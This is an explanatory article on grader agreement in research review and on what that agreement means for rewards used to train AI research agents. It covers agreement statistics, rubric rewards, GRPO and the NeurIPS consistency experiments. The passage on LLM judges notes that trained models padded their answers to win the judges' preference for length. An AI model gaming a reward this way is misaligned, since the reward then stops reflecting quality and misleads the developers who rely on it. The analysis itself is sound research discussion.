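# Grader agreement on the checkable parts of research and on its interpretation, and the effect on reward

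## What graders of research judge, and how agreement is measured

Grader agreement is the extent to which people or models that score the same piece of research give it the same grade. Journals and conferences have long cared about it because their reviewers are graders, and two reviewers of one paper often reach different verdicts. It now also matters to developers of AI research agents, which are language models that search the literature, run code and write up what they find. Developers train some of these agents on grades. A grader scores the agent's report, and training makes reports like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person or another language model, usually called an LLM (large language model) judge.

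One worry about training research agents on grades is that graders may agree well on what someone can check, such as whether the code runs or whether a number matches its source, but poorly on whether the conclusions follow from the results. A developer who averages the grades, or keeps only those on which graders agree, may then end up rewarding mostly the checkable parts. The agent would learn to write working code and accurate citations, but would learn much less about drawing sound conclusions. This worry combines an empirical claim about graders with a claim about the arithmetic of rewards. Both claims depend on what counts as interpretation and how one measures agreement.

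### Three kinds of judgement

Take a hospital that asks an agent whether text-message reminders reduce missed appointments, and that hands over the records of two rural clinics. The agent returns this (invented) report:

> The records cover 4,000 appointments. Patients who received a reminder missed 12% of their 2,000 appointments, and those who received none missed 18% of their 2,000. The attached script reproduces both figures. An earlier randomised trial in a city found a difference of 5 percentage points. Reminders therefore cut missed appointments by a third. No earlier study has covered rural clinics, and the finding could save health services a lot of money.

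Graders can settle some of this by a known procedure. They can run the script to see whether it prints 12% and 18%, count the appointments, look for the 5 points in the earlier trial, and confirm that 12 is a third less than 18. The parts that can be settled this way are the report's checkable components. The procedure may be slow and a grader may not bother with it, but two people who both carry it out properly should get the same answer.

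Interpretation is the step from results to conclusions, marked in this report by the word "therefore". It is sound if the results support the conclusion. One grader might doubt that they do, because a clinic can only text patients who have left a mobile number, and those patients may be younger or better organised than the rest, so they might have missed fewer appointments even without a reminder. The conclusion may therefore not follow even if every figure in the report is right. A second grader might reply that the city trial assigned reminders at random and found nearly the same difference, so the conclusion is probably true even if these records don't establish it. A script would not catch a mistake in either grader's reasoning.

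The last sentence of the report requires a value judgement about how novel, important or exciting the work is. A grader who runs a rural health service may find the work very important and a statistician may find it dull, even if they agree completely on whether the conclusion follows.

Checkable questions are not always easy to separate from interpretation and value judgements. A grader who searches patiently enough can check whether an earlier study of rural clinics exists, but whether being first matters is a value judgement. A grader can also check whether the analysis adjusted for age, but deciding whether that adjustment was enough requires interpretation, because the answer depends on what else could explain the difference.

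Real review forms mix checkable questions, interpretation and value judgements. The *Nature* journals give reviewers six criteria, which Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) reproduce in full in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. Judging whether the conclusions are robust and valid is a matter of interpretation. Judging originality and significance is a value judgement. The statistics criterion has a checkable part (whether the legend defines every error bar) and a part that needs more thought (whether the tests are appropriate). The validity criterion covers flaws serious enough to prevent publication, so a reviewer has to find a flaw and also decide how much it matters. Clarity of writing does not fit any of the three categories well.

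*Structured peer review* (Malički and Mehmani, 2024) gives the wording of nine questions on a reviewer form that the publisher Elsevier tried in 2022. One asks directly whether the data support the interpretation and the conclusions. Another asks whether the methods section has enough detail for someone to replicate the study. Attempting a replication would settle that second question, but a reviewer only estimates how the attempt would go, so the answer is still an opinion even though the question concerns something checkable.

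Grading terms can also mislead. When Kim and colleagues had scientists grade individual criticisms of papers for "significance", the scientists judged how much each criticism mattered for improving the paper. That is a value judgement, unrelated to statistical significance or to whether conclusions are sound. Overall scores and accept-or-reject verdicts are the hardest to interpret because they combine every judgement into one result. Two reviewers who give different overall scores may disagree about the code, whether the conclusions follow from the results, or the importance of the topic, and the score alone doesn't show which.

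### From grades to a reward

Training on grades is a form of reinforcement learning. The agent produces an output and receives a numerical reward for it, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make outputs with a high reward more likely.

The developer needs no grader for questions with a short known answer. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, describes rule-based rewards that compare the agent's answer with the correct one by exact match or word overlap. The clinic report has no answer key, and for open-ended work like it, the survey describes LLM judges that score the output against a rubric.

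A rubric is a list of grading criteria, and each separately scored statement in it is a rubric item. *Dr.Credit* (2026), which trains research agents this way, has a judge give each item a score *s* between 0 and 1, and takes the weighted average as the reward:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

Suppose the rubric for the clinic question has three items: the figures match the records (weight 2), the citation supports the 5-point figure (weight 1), and the conclusion allows for differences between the two groups of patients (weight 3). The report above satisfies the first two and fails the third, so its reward is 3/6, or 0.5. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a close variant of this scoring to train an agent that writes long, cited answers. Its judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 per item, and some items describe bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make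 the citations look precise.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also tests a version in which the judge reads all the rubric items and gives a single overall score. The developer then doesn't have to tune weights, but the judge decides anew for each report how much a working script counts relative to a sound conclusion.

The simplest way to combine several graders' scores is to take the mean, which Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) write in *Judging the Judges* as the sum of the scores divided by the number of graders. If one grader gives the clinic report 0.5 and another gives it 0.7, the reward is 0.6.

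The choice of judge makes a considerable difference to how much a model improves in training. Liu and colleagues trained the same small model on medical questions with the same rubrics under five different judges. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the five trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, and the untrained model scored 0.257. The models trained with the best and worst judges differed by 0.043, about as much as the model with the worst judge gained from training (0.039). The exact figures deserve some caution because the test covered medical answers, not research reports, and its grader, GPT-4o-mini, was also one of the five training judges.

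The research-agent projects above mostly use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which trains the agent on how each report's reward compares with the others in a group, rather than on the reward itself. The agent writes a group of reports on the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each report's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the report's advantage. Four reports with rewards of 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.6 and advantages of roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the last report more likely and the first one less likely, and the middle two contribute nothing.

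So the agent learns only from differences between outputs. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tracks how often every response in a group receives the same reward, because the agent learns nothing from such a group. Likewise, if all the reports on the clinic question cite the trial correctly, the citation item adds the same amount to each report's reward, and the algorithm removes that amount when it subtracts the mean, whatever the item's weight. Shao and colleagues therefore delete the rubric items that their system generates during training once those items no longer separate the agent's answers, and keep the ones whose scores have the widest spread. This spread between outputs is separate from disagreement between graders about one output, although both appear as variation in the grades.

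Rewards often include separate terms for checkable components. Shao and colleagues add rewards for format, use of search and quality of citations. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), another method for training agents that write research reports, does the same and gives the rubric score the largest weight. In such a system, a citation can earn reward twice, through a rubric item and through the citation term.

People grade too slowly to score every report during training, so developers who want human grades tend to collect them beforehand, often as comparisons between two outputs. They then train a reward model on these grades to predict how good a person would find a new output, and use the prediction as the reward. Any disagreements among the graders are therefore part of the reward model's training data.

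### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases in which two graders give the same grade. For a yes-or-no question:

P = (both yes + both no) / all cases

Its weakness is that graders can agree by luck, and they do so more often when the grades are lopsided. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, calculate how often two graders agree if their answers are statistically independent. If each says yes half the time, they agree in 50% of cases. If each says yes 70% of the time, they agree in 58%, and at 90% they agree in 82%.

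Chance-corrected statistics try to take the luck out. Cohen's kappa asks how far the observed agreement exceeds the agreement of two independent graders with the same habits. With p₁ and p₂ for the share of cases in which each grader says yes:

kappa = (P − E) / (1 − E), where E = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree and 0 when they agree exactly as often as independent graders would.

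Gwet's AC1 has the same shape with a different correction. If m is the average of p₁ and p₂:

AC1 = (P − G) / (1 − G), where G = 2m(1 − m)

G is based on the assumption that graders are sure of most cases and guess yes or no at random on the rest. Chance agreement then occurs only when at least one grader is guessing, and half of those cases end in agreement. Nobody can observe how often graders guess, so Gwet estimates it from the balance of yes and no grades, treating a more even split as a sign of more guessing.

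Now let two graders read 100 reports and answer two questions about each. The counts are invented.

| | Do the figures match their sources? | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 84 | 43 |
| Only grader 1 says yes | 8 | 7 |
| Only grader 2 says yes | 7 | 8 |
| Both say no | 1 | 42 |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

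On the first question, grader 1 says yes 92 times and grader 2 says yes 91 times. For kappa, E = 0.92 × 0.91 + 0.08 × 0.09 = 0.844. The observed agreement of 0.85 is barely higher, so kappa is 0.006/0.156, or about 0.04. For AC1, m = 0.915 and G = 2 × 0.915 × 0.085 = 0.156, so AC1 is 0.694/0.844, or about 0.82. On the second question, both graders say yes about half the time, so E and G are both about 0.50 and both statistics are about 0.35/0.50 = 0.70.

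The graders match on 85 reports in each column, and the columns differ only in how skewed the grades are. Percent agreement is therefore the same for both components, but agreement is far better on interpretation by kappa and better on the checkable component by AC1. Someone who reports only one of these statistics can support any of three conclusions with the same grades. These numbers are invented, but the choice of statistic can also reverse which of two criteria shows the better agreement in the data of Kim and colleagues.

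We should also expect the skew in the first column in practice, because a competent agent gets most of its figures right, so most grades on that question will be yes. The paper *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that this paradox of kappa tends to appear once one of two outcomes makes up more than about 60% of cases. As agents improve, kappa on checkable questions could fall steadily even though the graders work exactly as before.

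Statisticians dispute which correction is right. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of the handbook in which Kilem Gwet sets out his own statistic among others, objects that kappa treats every case as if the graders might have answered independently, so E does not describe anything that happened when graders mostly agree for good reasons. Vach and Gerke object to AC1 because G, for two graders with the same share of yes, is the probability that independent graders *disagree*. (In the first column, E and G add up to almost exactly 1.) As a result, AC1 can be high even when the graders' answers are unrelated. In their example, both graders say yes 90% of the time and agree on 80% of cases, the lowest agreement those shares allow, yet AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

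The low kappa in the first column is a concern if the grades are used as a reward. At least one grader said no to 16 of the reports, and both said no to only one of those. The graders agree that figures are mostly right, but hardly at all on which reports have wrong ones. Training needs the second kind of agreement because it learns from differences between outputs. However, the sample contains too few doubtful cases for a kappa of 0.04 to show that graders cannot agree on whether figures match. The full table of counts is more useful than any single coefficient, and separate agreement figures for yes and for no are nearly as useful as the table.

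Verbal labels make the confusion worse. Many papers describe coefficients using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa, on which anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted the cut-offs were arbitrary. Vach and Gerke add that the scale should not be applied to AC1, which is usually higher than kappa on the same data. On that scale, the first column shows "slight" or "almost perfect" agreement, depending on the statistic.

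Studies of research grading often use two more measures. One is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the grades were shuffled among the outputs. It works with any number of graders and with missing grades, and on an ordered scale it can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones. With two graders and two possible answers, it behaves much like kappa, and it is about 0.04 and 0.70 for the two columns above.

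The intraclass correlation is used for numerical scores, such as ratings from 1 to 10. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs rather than from the graders. The same idea can be used to split a single score into a part common to all graders and a part specific to one. The correlation has several versions, and papers do not always state which they used. If one grader gives three reports 6, 7 and 8 and another gives them 4, 5 and 6, the version that measures only consistency is 1, because the graders rank and space the reports identically. The version that requires equal scores is about 0.33. Some papers also report the correlation for the average of several graders, which is normally higher than the correlation for a single grader.

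The intraclass correlation has its own form of the skew problem. If the graders' errors have a variance of 1 and the true quality of the reports has a variance of 4, the correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. If the same graders score a more uniform batch, with a quality variance of 0.5, it drops to 0.33. A low value may therefore reflect erratic graders or reports that hardly differ in quality.

### Agreement, accuracy and checkability

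Each of these statistics measures only how much graders agree with one another, not whether they are right. Two hurried graders of the clinic report may agree completely because both notice that 12 is less than 18 and both accept the "therefore", even though the inference is weak.

Biases that judges share produce this kind of agreement on a larger scale. Earlier studies had found that LLM judges favour longer answers, and Liu and colleagues saw the effect in training. The untrained model's answers averaged about 1,600 characters. After training, the average was between about 3,000 and 4,700 under each of the four judges for which they give lengths. Some of the extra text may have been useful, since a fuller medical answer can be better. But a panel of judges that all favour length will agree on a high score for a padded report, which will make their scores look reliable.

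Graders can also fail to check what they could have checked. Malički and Mehmani list shortcomings that earlier studies had found in peer review, including undetected flaws in methods and incorrect use of references, which are among the easiest things in a paper to check. Kim and colleagues measured such failures more directly by comparing criticisms from AI reviewers with those from the journals' own reviewers on 82 papers. They estimated that no human reviewer had raised 26% of the AI criticisms. Scientists from the relevant fields judged 81.8% of these unmatched criticisms correct, though the figure is inexact because most papers had only one scientist judging them. Still, it implies that there were a good number of real flaws that all of a paper's human reviewers missed. A count of matching verdicts would record these shared omissions as agreement.

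High agreement does not make a judgement checkable. If the clinic report had concluded that text messages cure asthma, every grader would reject the conclusion, but they would still be using judgement. A question is checkable if some procedure would settle it, whereas agreement depends on what the graders actually did. If ten graders split evenly over a checkable question, such as whether the cited trial contains the 5-point figure, the most likely explanation is that some of them never opened the trial.

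## What the NeurIPS consistency experiments measured

The most direct evidence of how often reviewers reach different verdicts on the same research comes from two experiments at Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, formerly NIPS), a leading machine-learning conference. In 2014 and again in 2021, the organisers gave about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees and compared the decisions. Both experiments concern overall scores and accept-or-reject verdicts, so they are fairly good evidence of how much reviewers disagree, but much weaker evidence of what they disagree on.

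### The two experiments

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the first experiment as program chairs of the 2014 conference. Lawrence (2021), in *A Retrospective on the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, describes how they chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions for double review and divided the reviewers between two committees at random. They placed the area chairs, who supervise a paper's reviewers and recommend a decision, so that both committees had the expertise they needed. Before reviewing began, Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers and Lawrence predicted 20%. Four papers dropped out, and the committees disagreed on 43 of the other 166, which is 25.9%. (Some accounts round this to 25%.)

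Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran a larger experiment as program chairs in 2021 and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). They assigned each duplicated paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and split them at random between the two copies. Unlike the area chairs in 2014, the committees did not know which papers had a second copy. They disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%.

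| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 462 |
| Authors withdrew both copies after seeing reviews | – | 118 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances that the other committee did not share | 49.4% | 50.6% |

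The random baseline is the disagreement between two committees that accept papers by lottery. If each accepts a share *a* of the papers, they disagree on 2*a*(1 − *a*) of them, which is 35.1% at the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than that. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the counts in the table, is 0.33 for 2014 and 0.34 for 2021.

A disagreement rate of 23% means that about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if other people had reviewed the submissions. The disagreement rate is lower than half because most papers are rejected, and the committees agree on most of the rejections. In 2021, the two committees made 401 acceptances in total, and 203 of these were for papers that the other committee did not accept.

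The 2014 and 2021 figures are easy to confuse. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) points out that 50.6% is the share of acceptances that the other committee reversed in 2021, but the share that it upheld in 2014. An early estimate for 2014 was also too high. John Langford argued in Communications of the ACM that the 26% disagreement rate understated the problem, and he put the share of reversed acceptances at about 60%. Dividing half of 26% by the conference's 22% acceptance rate gives roughly that figure. But the two committees accepted about 26% of the duplicated papers, and dividing by that rate instead gives about half.

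Some features of the 2021 data make the committees look more consistent than they were, and others make them look less consistent. The 118 withdrawn papers count as agreements, although no committee decided on them. Huang calculates that the disagreement rate without them is 26.6%. Disagreement may have been increased by authors who put more effort into answering the reviews of the copy with better scores. For 50 papers, the authors commented only on that copy. Many of the disagreements were also close calls. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might move up or down, and when Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting these close calls as disagreements, the rate fell to 16.0%.

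### How much of a score reviewers share

Verdicts are a crude measure because a small difference in scores can turn an acceptance into a rejection. Cortes and Lawrence therefore also modelled the scores themselves, which ran from 1 to 10. *Reviewer Calibration for NIPS* (2014) sets out the model, in which the score that reviewer *j* gives to paper *i* is a sum of three parts:

score = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

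The first part, *f*, belongs to the paper and is the same for every reviewer. The second, *b*, is the reviewer's offset, or how generous or harsh that person is with all papers. The third, *e*, is what this reviewer thinks of this paper beyond what the other two parts explain. The model treats all three as normally distributed random quantities and estimates how much each varies. It can separate *b* from *e* because most reviewers grade several papers. If a reviewer scores every paper a point below the other reviewers, the difference is part of *b*, but if they are a point below on one paper and a point above on the next, the differences are part of *e*.

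*A Retrospective on the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* estimates a variance of 1.28 for differences between papers, 0.24 for how harsh or lenient each reviewer is, and 1.27 for individual opinion. The corresponding standard deviations are about 1.1, 0.5 and 1.1 points on the scale. Differences in harshness therefore account for little of the disagreement between reviewers.

The shared variance, ρ (rho), is the fraction of the variation in single reviewers' scores that is common to all reviewers. For the raw scores it is 1.28/(1.28 + 0.24 + 1.27), or 0.46. If a conference calibrates scores by subtracting each reviewer's estimated offset, ρ rises to 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50. Cortes and Lawrence conclude from this that half of a single reviewer's calibrated score is subjective. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe it as half of the variance in "recommendations", which could suggest committee decisions,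 but those draw on several reviewers.

Lawrence adds that the duplicated papers back up the even split, because the two committees' scores had a correlation of roughly 50%. The more exact figure is 0.55. However, this is a correlation between *mean* scores, and it should be well above ρ. Averaging over *k* reviewers leaves the shared part as it is and divides the variance of the individual part by *k*. The expected correlation between two such means is given by the Spearman–Brown formula:

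R = *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

What follows is arithmetic on the published figures. Lawrence put the number of reviews at around 6,000, which is a little over three for each submission or copy. With three reviewers and ρ = 0.50, the committees' means should correlate at 1.5/2 = 0.75. Turning the formula round gives the ρ that would produce the observed correlation:

ρ = R / (*k* − (*k* − 1)R) = 0.55 / (3 − 1.10) = 0.29

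By this calculation, reviewers share a bit less than a third of the variation in their scores. ρ would be 0.38 with two reviewers per committee and 0.23 with four. The sample is also small, at 166 papers, so the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.43 to 0.65. That corresponds to a ρ between 0.20 and 0.38, which is below 0.50 even at the upper end.

The 2021 experiment supports the same conclusion with five times as many papers. The committees' mean scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards. Huang converts the second figure into a ρ of 0.26 if each committee had four reviewers and 0.32 if it had three. Four is more likely, because a public copy of the 2021 reviews averages 3.88 per paper. However, Huang warns that nobody has documented how the papers in that copy were selected.

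A likely reason for the gap between 0.50 and 0.29 is that reviewers on the same committee talk to each other. Lawrence fitted the model to a file of reviews dated 6 September 2014, five days after the conference made its preliminary decisions. By then, the reviewers of a paper had read one another's reviews and had time to move their scores closer together. The model has no term for this, so it attributes any closeness in their scores to the paper. The correlation between committees does not have this problem, because members of one committee never spoke to members of the other.

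Huang makes the same argument about a similar model of reviews from ICLR, another machine-learning conference. The model estimates ρ at 0.38 for 2021 and predicts a correlation of 0.67 between two committees of four. The correlation between the NeurIPS committees was only 0.59. Huang is cautious about the cause of the lower correlation, because the papers submitted to the two conferences may differ in how much their quality varies, which would also affect the correlation.

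The 2021 scores are consistent with this explanation. If discussion had helped reviewers judge a paper's quality more accurately, the two committees' scores should have moved closer together, but the correlation between them rose by only 0.011.

For graders who score a report without conferring, a shared fraction of about 0.3 is therefore a better guide than 0.5. But this figure describes overall scores for conference papers, and the fraction could be quite different for a single rubric item.

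Each of the two fractions also mixes the checkable part of a review with the interpretive part. Lawrence calls *f* "objective quality", but it contains anything that reviewers have in common, including a shared taste for fashionable topics. The individual part, *e*, contains more than opinion. If only one of three reviewers notices that a proof fails, that reviewer's low score goes mostly into *e*, even though anyone who worked through the proof would have to agree that it fails.

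### Agreement on the parts of a paper

Neither experiment reported agreement by component. In 2021, reviewers were asked to discuss originality, quality, clarity and significance in writing, but to give the paper only one overall rating. In 2014, reviewers scored quality and, on a two-level scale, potential impact, and commented on soundness and originality in words. NIPS 2016 collected separate scores for several criteria but did not send papers to two independent committees.

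The components of a reviewer's judgment can't be recovered from the overall score. In 2014, the lowest grade, 1, meant "Trivial or wrong or known". If one reviewer gives a paper 1 because its main theorem is false and another gives it 1 because the result is already in a textbook, their scores agree perfectly even though they found different faults.

The idea that these reviewers agreed more on verifiable elements comes from Cortes and Lawrence, who remarked that novelty is subjective while rigour is more objective. The remark is reasonable, since they had run the conference, but they did not measure it. It also contrasts rigour with novelty, which is a value judgement. Interpretation arguably counts as rigour, because the 2014 reviewer instructions put technical soundness and whether the results support the claims under the same heading, "Quality". The remark therefore gives no reason to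 think that reviewers agree less on whether conclusions follow than on whether a proof is correct.

There is some indirect evidence that value judgements cause disagreement. NeurIPS selects a few accepted papers for talks or short "spotlight" presentations, partly by how much they would interest a broad audience. In 2021, the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers, with only 3 in common, which is 8% better than random selection. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, the organisers' first account, reports that more than half of the spotlights chosen by either committee were rejected outright by the other. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that choosing papers to highlight may be more subjective than scoring them. However, picking the top 3% is also harder than picking the top quarter, because small errors in the scores affect a short list more.

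Authors disagree about value as well. In a survey at the same conference, co-authors ranked their joint papers by scientific contribution and disagreed about a third of the time. Careless reading is unlikely to explain much of this, since they presumably knew what was in their own papers.

The area chairs' accounts of the 2021 splits fit less well with the idea that reviewers agree on what can be checked. After the decisions came out, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the chairs and senior chairs of the 203 disputed papers what the other committee had written, and received answers about 99 of the papers. In 48% of the answers, the chair said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee, and in 7%, the chair thought the other committee had been right. The written comments described real disputes about the value of a contribution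 or the severity of its limitations. In other cases, one committee had found a significant problem the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or close earlier work.

An incorrect proof and a result that already appeared in an earlier paper are both checkable faults. These splits arose because only one committee found the fault, so they did not require a dispute over interpretation. Beygelzimer and colleagues do not say how many of the 99 papers fell into this group, so it could be small. The chairs who answered may also have been more diligent than the rest. Still, a split verdict does not necessarily mean that the question was subjective.

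Reviewers also disagreed about which papers to flag for a separate ethics review, for example over privacy or copyright. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Percent agreement is 96% because both sets left nearly every paper unflagged, while kappa is only 0.11 (both figures are calculated from the counts). Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to uncertainty about what to flag. The flags show that a specific yes-or-no question can produce very poor agreement when each reviewer has to decide what to look for. They are not a clean test of agreement on a checkable component, because reviewers can often check whether a dataset contains copyrighted material but must judge whether this warrants an ethics review.

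Agreement within a committee is also weaker evidence than it seems. For 24 duplicated papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite verdicts. An organiser who saw only one committee would have thought the decision was clear.

### Consistent decisions and correct decisions

Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating consistency as the goal. A conference could make its decisions perfectly consistent by accepting the papers with the most references, but those decisions would have almost nothing to do with the quality of the research. The example matters for rewards because the number of references is fully checkable, so a developer who chose grading criteria only for how well graders agree on them would rate this one very highly.

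Lawrence goes further in one of his concluding slides, writing that "Inconsistent errors are better than consistent errors". If committees make different mistakes, a good paper that one of them rejects has a fair chance with the next, rather than being rejected by all of them. More than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other high-quality venues. Inconsistent errors are also better for averaging, since independent errors partly cancel out in a mean and shared errors remain.

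About seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' quality scores for the 2014 papers with the papers' citation counts. They found no correlation among the accepted papers, but among the rejected papers they could trace to a later publication, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the review process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

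Accepted papers mostly have high scores, which makes any correlation between score and citations harder to detect. Citations also measure influence, so they test reviewers' value judgements more than their judgement of soundness. A paper with an unsupported conclusion can collect hundreds of citations if its topic is popular. The finding is evidence that agreement on a high score would not have guaranteed an influential paper, but it doesn't show whether reviewers correctly judged which conclusions followed from the results.

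Language models have made consistent verdicts much easier to obtain. *APRES* (2026), a system for revising and evaluating papers, includes a test in which committees of language models decide which papers to accept. These committees disagreed with each other less often than the human committees, whose disagreement rates were 23% and 25.9%. But this comparison depends on how many papers each committee accepts. Two committees that each accept only 5% of papers cannot disagree on more than 10% of them, however badly they choose. The low disagreement may also reflect shared biases from similar training, since it was particularly low between models from the same family, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3.

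## Agreement criterion by criterion on human research

The NeurIPS experiments compared only overall scores and verdicts, but other studies asked reviewers to grade several criteria separately. In two of them, reviewers judged whether the evidence supports the conclusions, the judgement that a reward might neglect. Most of the others compare a broad score for soundness or quality with value judgements such as novelty, so they are much weaker evidence about interpretation.

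### Whether the evidence supports the conclusions

Malički and Mehmani drew a random sample of the 220 journals that used the reviewer form Elsevier tried in 2022, and analysed 107 manuscripts from 23 of them, each with two reviewers. Agreement was lowest on whether the statistics are appropriate and well described, where the two reviewers agreed for 52% of the manuscripts. They agreed for 53% on whether the data support the interpretation and conclusions, for 60% on whether the methods section has enough detail for a replication, and for 72% on whether the structure, flow or writing needs improving. The last three results fit the idea that interpretation is harder to agree on, but the statistics result fits less well because part of that question is checkable.

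These percentages rest on a lenient definition of agreement. Reviewers answered every question in free text except the one about language editing, which had a yes-or-no menu. Malički and Mehmani sorted the answers into five categories: yes, no, not applicable, yes with suggestions, and no with suggestions. They counted two answers in the same category as full agreement, even if the reviewers made entirely different suggestions, and a plain yes and a yes with suggestions as partial agreement. The published figures combine full and partial agreement, so they measure only whether both reviewers gave the same basic answer, regardless of their suggestions.

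The figures are also not corrected for chance, which alone would produce at least 50% agreement on a yes-or-no question if both reviewers say yes equally often. For example, the reviewers agreed in 58% of cases on whether a manuscript needed language editing. If nearly all of them answered that question, kappa is at most (0.58 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.16, which means agreement was only slightly better than chance. Malički and Mehmani suspect that reviewers differ in how many mistakes they will tolerate, and that their standards differ on the other questions too.

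Missing answers make agreement look lower than it was. Malički and Mehmani calculated agreement as a share of all 107 manuscripts, including those where they could not compare the answers because a reviewer had skipped the question, written "not applicable" or pointed to an attachment. Ten reviewers skipped the question about conclusions, more than skipped any other. If those ten were all reviewing different manuscripts, the reviewers agreed on 57 of the remaining 97 (59%). Reviewers probably answered "not applicable" more often to the statistics question, because some papers contain no statistics.

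The sample is also too small to rank the questions reliably. The difference between 60% and 53% is seven manuscripts, and each percentage has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The gap of 20 manuscripts between conclusions and structure and flow is harder to attribute to chance, but no known procedure settles whether a paper flows well. Malički and Mehmani think reviewers agreed on structure because researchers in the same discipline tend to follow the same conventions. On two questions that come closer to being checkable, reviewers agreed on 67% of manuscripts about whether the limitations are clearly stated, but on only 58% about whether the objectives are.

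The statistics question is hard to classify because it covers analyses, controls, sampling and reporting. One reviewer may answer no because a confidence interval is missing, and another may answer yes because the test suits the data. The 52% agreement on it is therefore evidence against the claim that reviewers agree on everything technical, but it doesn't show that they disagree about checkable details.

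One advantage of the form is that every reviewer has to consider the same topics. Of the 214 reviewers, 105 also pasted in what looked like a conventional report, and these reports covered a median of four of the form's nine topics. In 37 of them, the reviewer did not comment on the conclusions or their interpretation. Two conventional reviews can therefore end in different recommendations because the reviewers considered different topics. With the form, reviewers' final recommendations matched exactly for 41% of manuscripts, up from 31% in the same journals between 2019 and 2021, although the comparison was not randomised.

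Research on COVID-19 policies provides much clearer evidence that interpretation is harder to agree on. Haber, Clarke-Deelder and colleagues (2021), in *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, appraised published studies that estimated how a policy, such as a stay-at-home order, had affected infections or deaths. They recruited 23 reviewers with relevant experience, trained them in two meetings and gave them a written guide. Three randomly chosen reviewers rated each study independently, then met to agree on a consensus rating. The reviewers fully appraised 27 studies, answering four specific questions and giving an overall rating, each on a four-step scale from "no" to "yes".

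Reviewers agreed most on whether the study shows a graph of the outcome over time, which a reviewer can mostly settle by looking. Krippendorff's alpha for that criterion was 0.59. Alpha was 0.44 on whether the study allows a suitable delay between the policy and its effect, and 0.34 on whether it assumes a suitable shape, such as a straight line, for the course the epidemic would have taken without the policy. It was only 0.15 on whether anything the study did not adjust for could have changed the outcome over the same period. For the overall rating of whether the design could identify the policy's effect, alpha was 0.16.

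The question about concurrent changes calls for interpretation in the strict sense, because a reviewer has to think of rival explanations and decide whether the analysis deals with them. The same doubt arises in the clinic report, where patients who left a mobile number might have missed fewer appointments even without a reminder. The study's questions are about whether a conclusion follows, not about novelty or importance, so the study is more relevant to rewards than most research on peer review.

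Skewed ratings can lower alpha, as they can kappa, and only 3 of the 27 studies passed on concurrent changes in the consensus round. But skew cannot explain the low alpha for the overall rating, because 34 of the 75 individual ratings were passes, close to an even split. The small sample is a bigger concern, because Haber and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and with 27 studies the intervals would be wide. The order of the two middle questions could easily be due to chance, though the gap between 0.59 and 0.15 is less likely to be.

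The same reviewers, who were experts with a written guide, also often disagreed on a question that is mostly checkable. Before rating a study, they had to say which type of design it used, which depends mainly on how many time points it covers before the policy and whether it compares places with and without the policy. All three reviewers chose the same type for only 12 of the 36 eligible studies, and all three answers differed for 8. This was partly because at least one reviewer had marked the study as ineligible in 11 cases. Haber and colleagues give no alpha for this question, so it can't be ranked with the others.

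In 21 of the 27 cases, the reviewers' consensus on the overall rating equalled the lowest of their individual ratings, and in the other 6 it was one step higher. Of the individual ratings, 45% were passes, but only 11% of studies passed by consensus (4 of 36, counting nine that failed automatically because of their design). Haber and colleagues conclude that discussion brings out problems that reviewers working alone miss. If they are right, much of the disagreement arose because reviewers had noticed different problems. Once someone points out that schools closed in the same week as the policy under study began, for example, the others can hardly deny that it matters.

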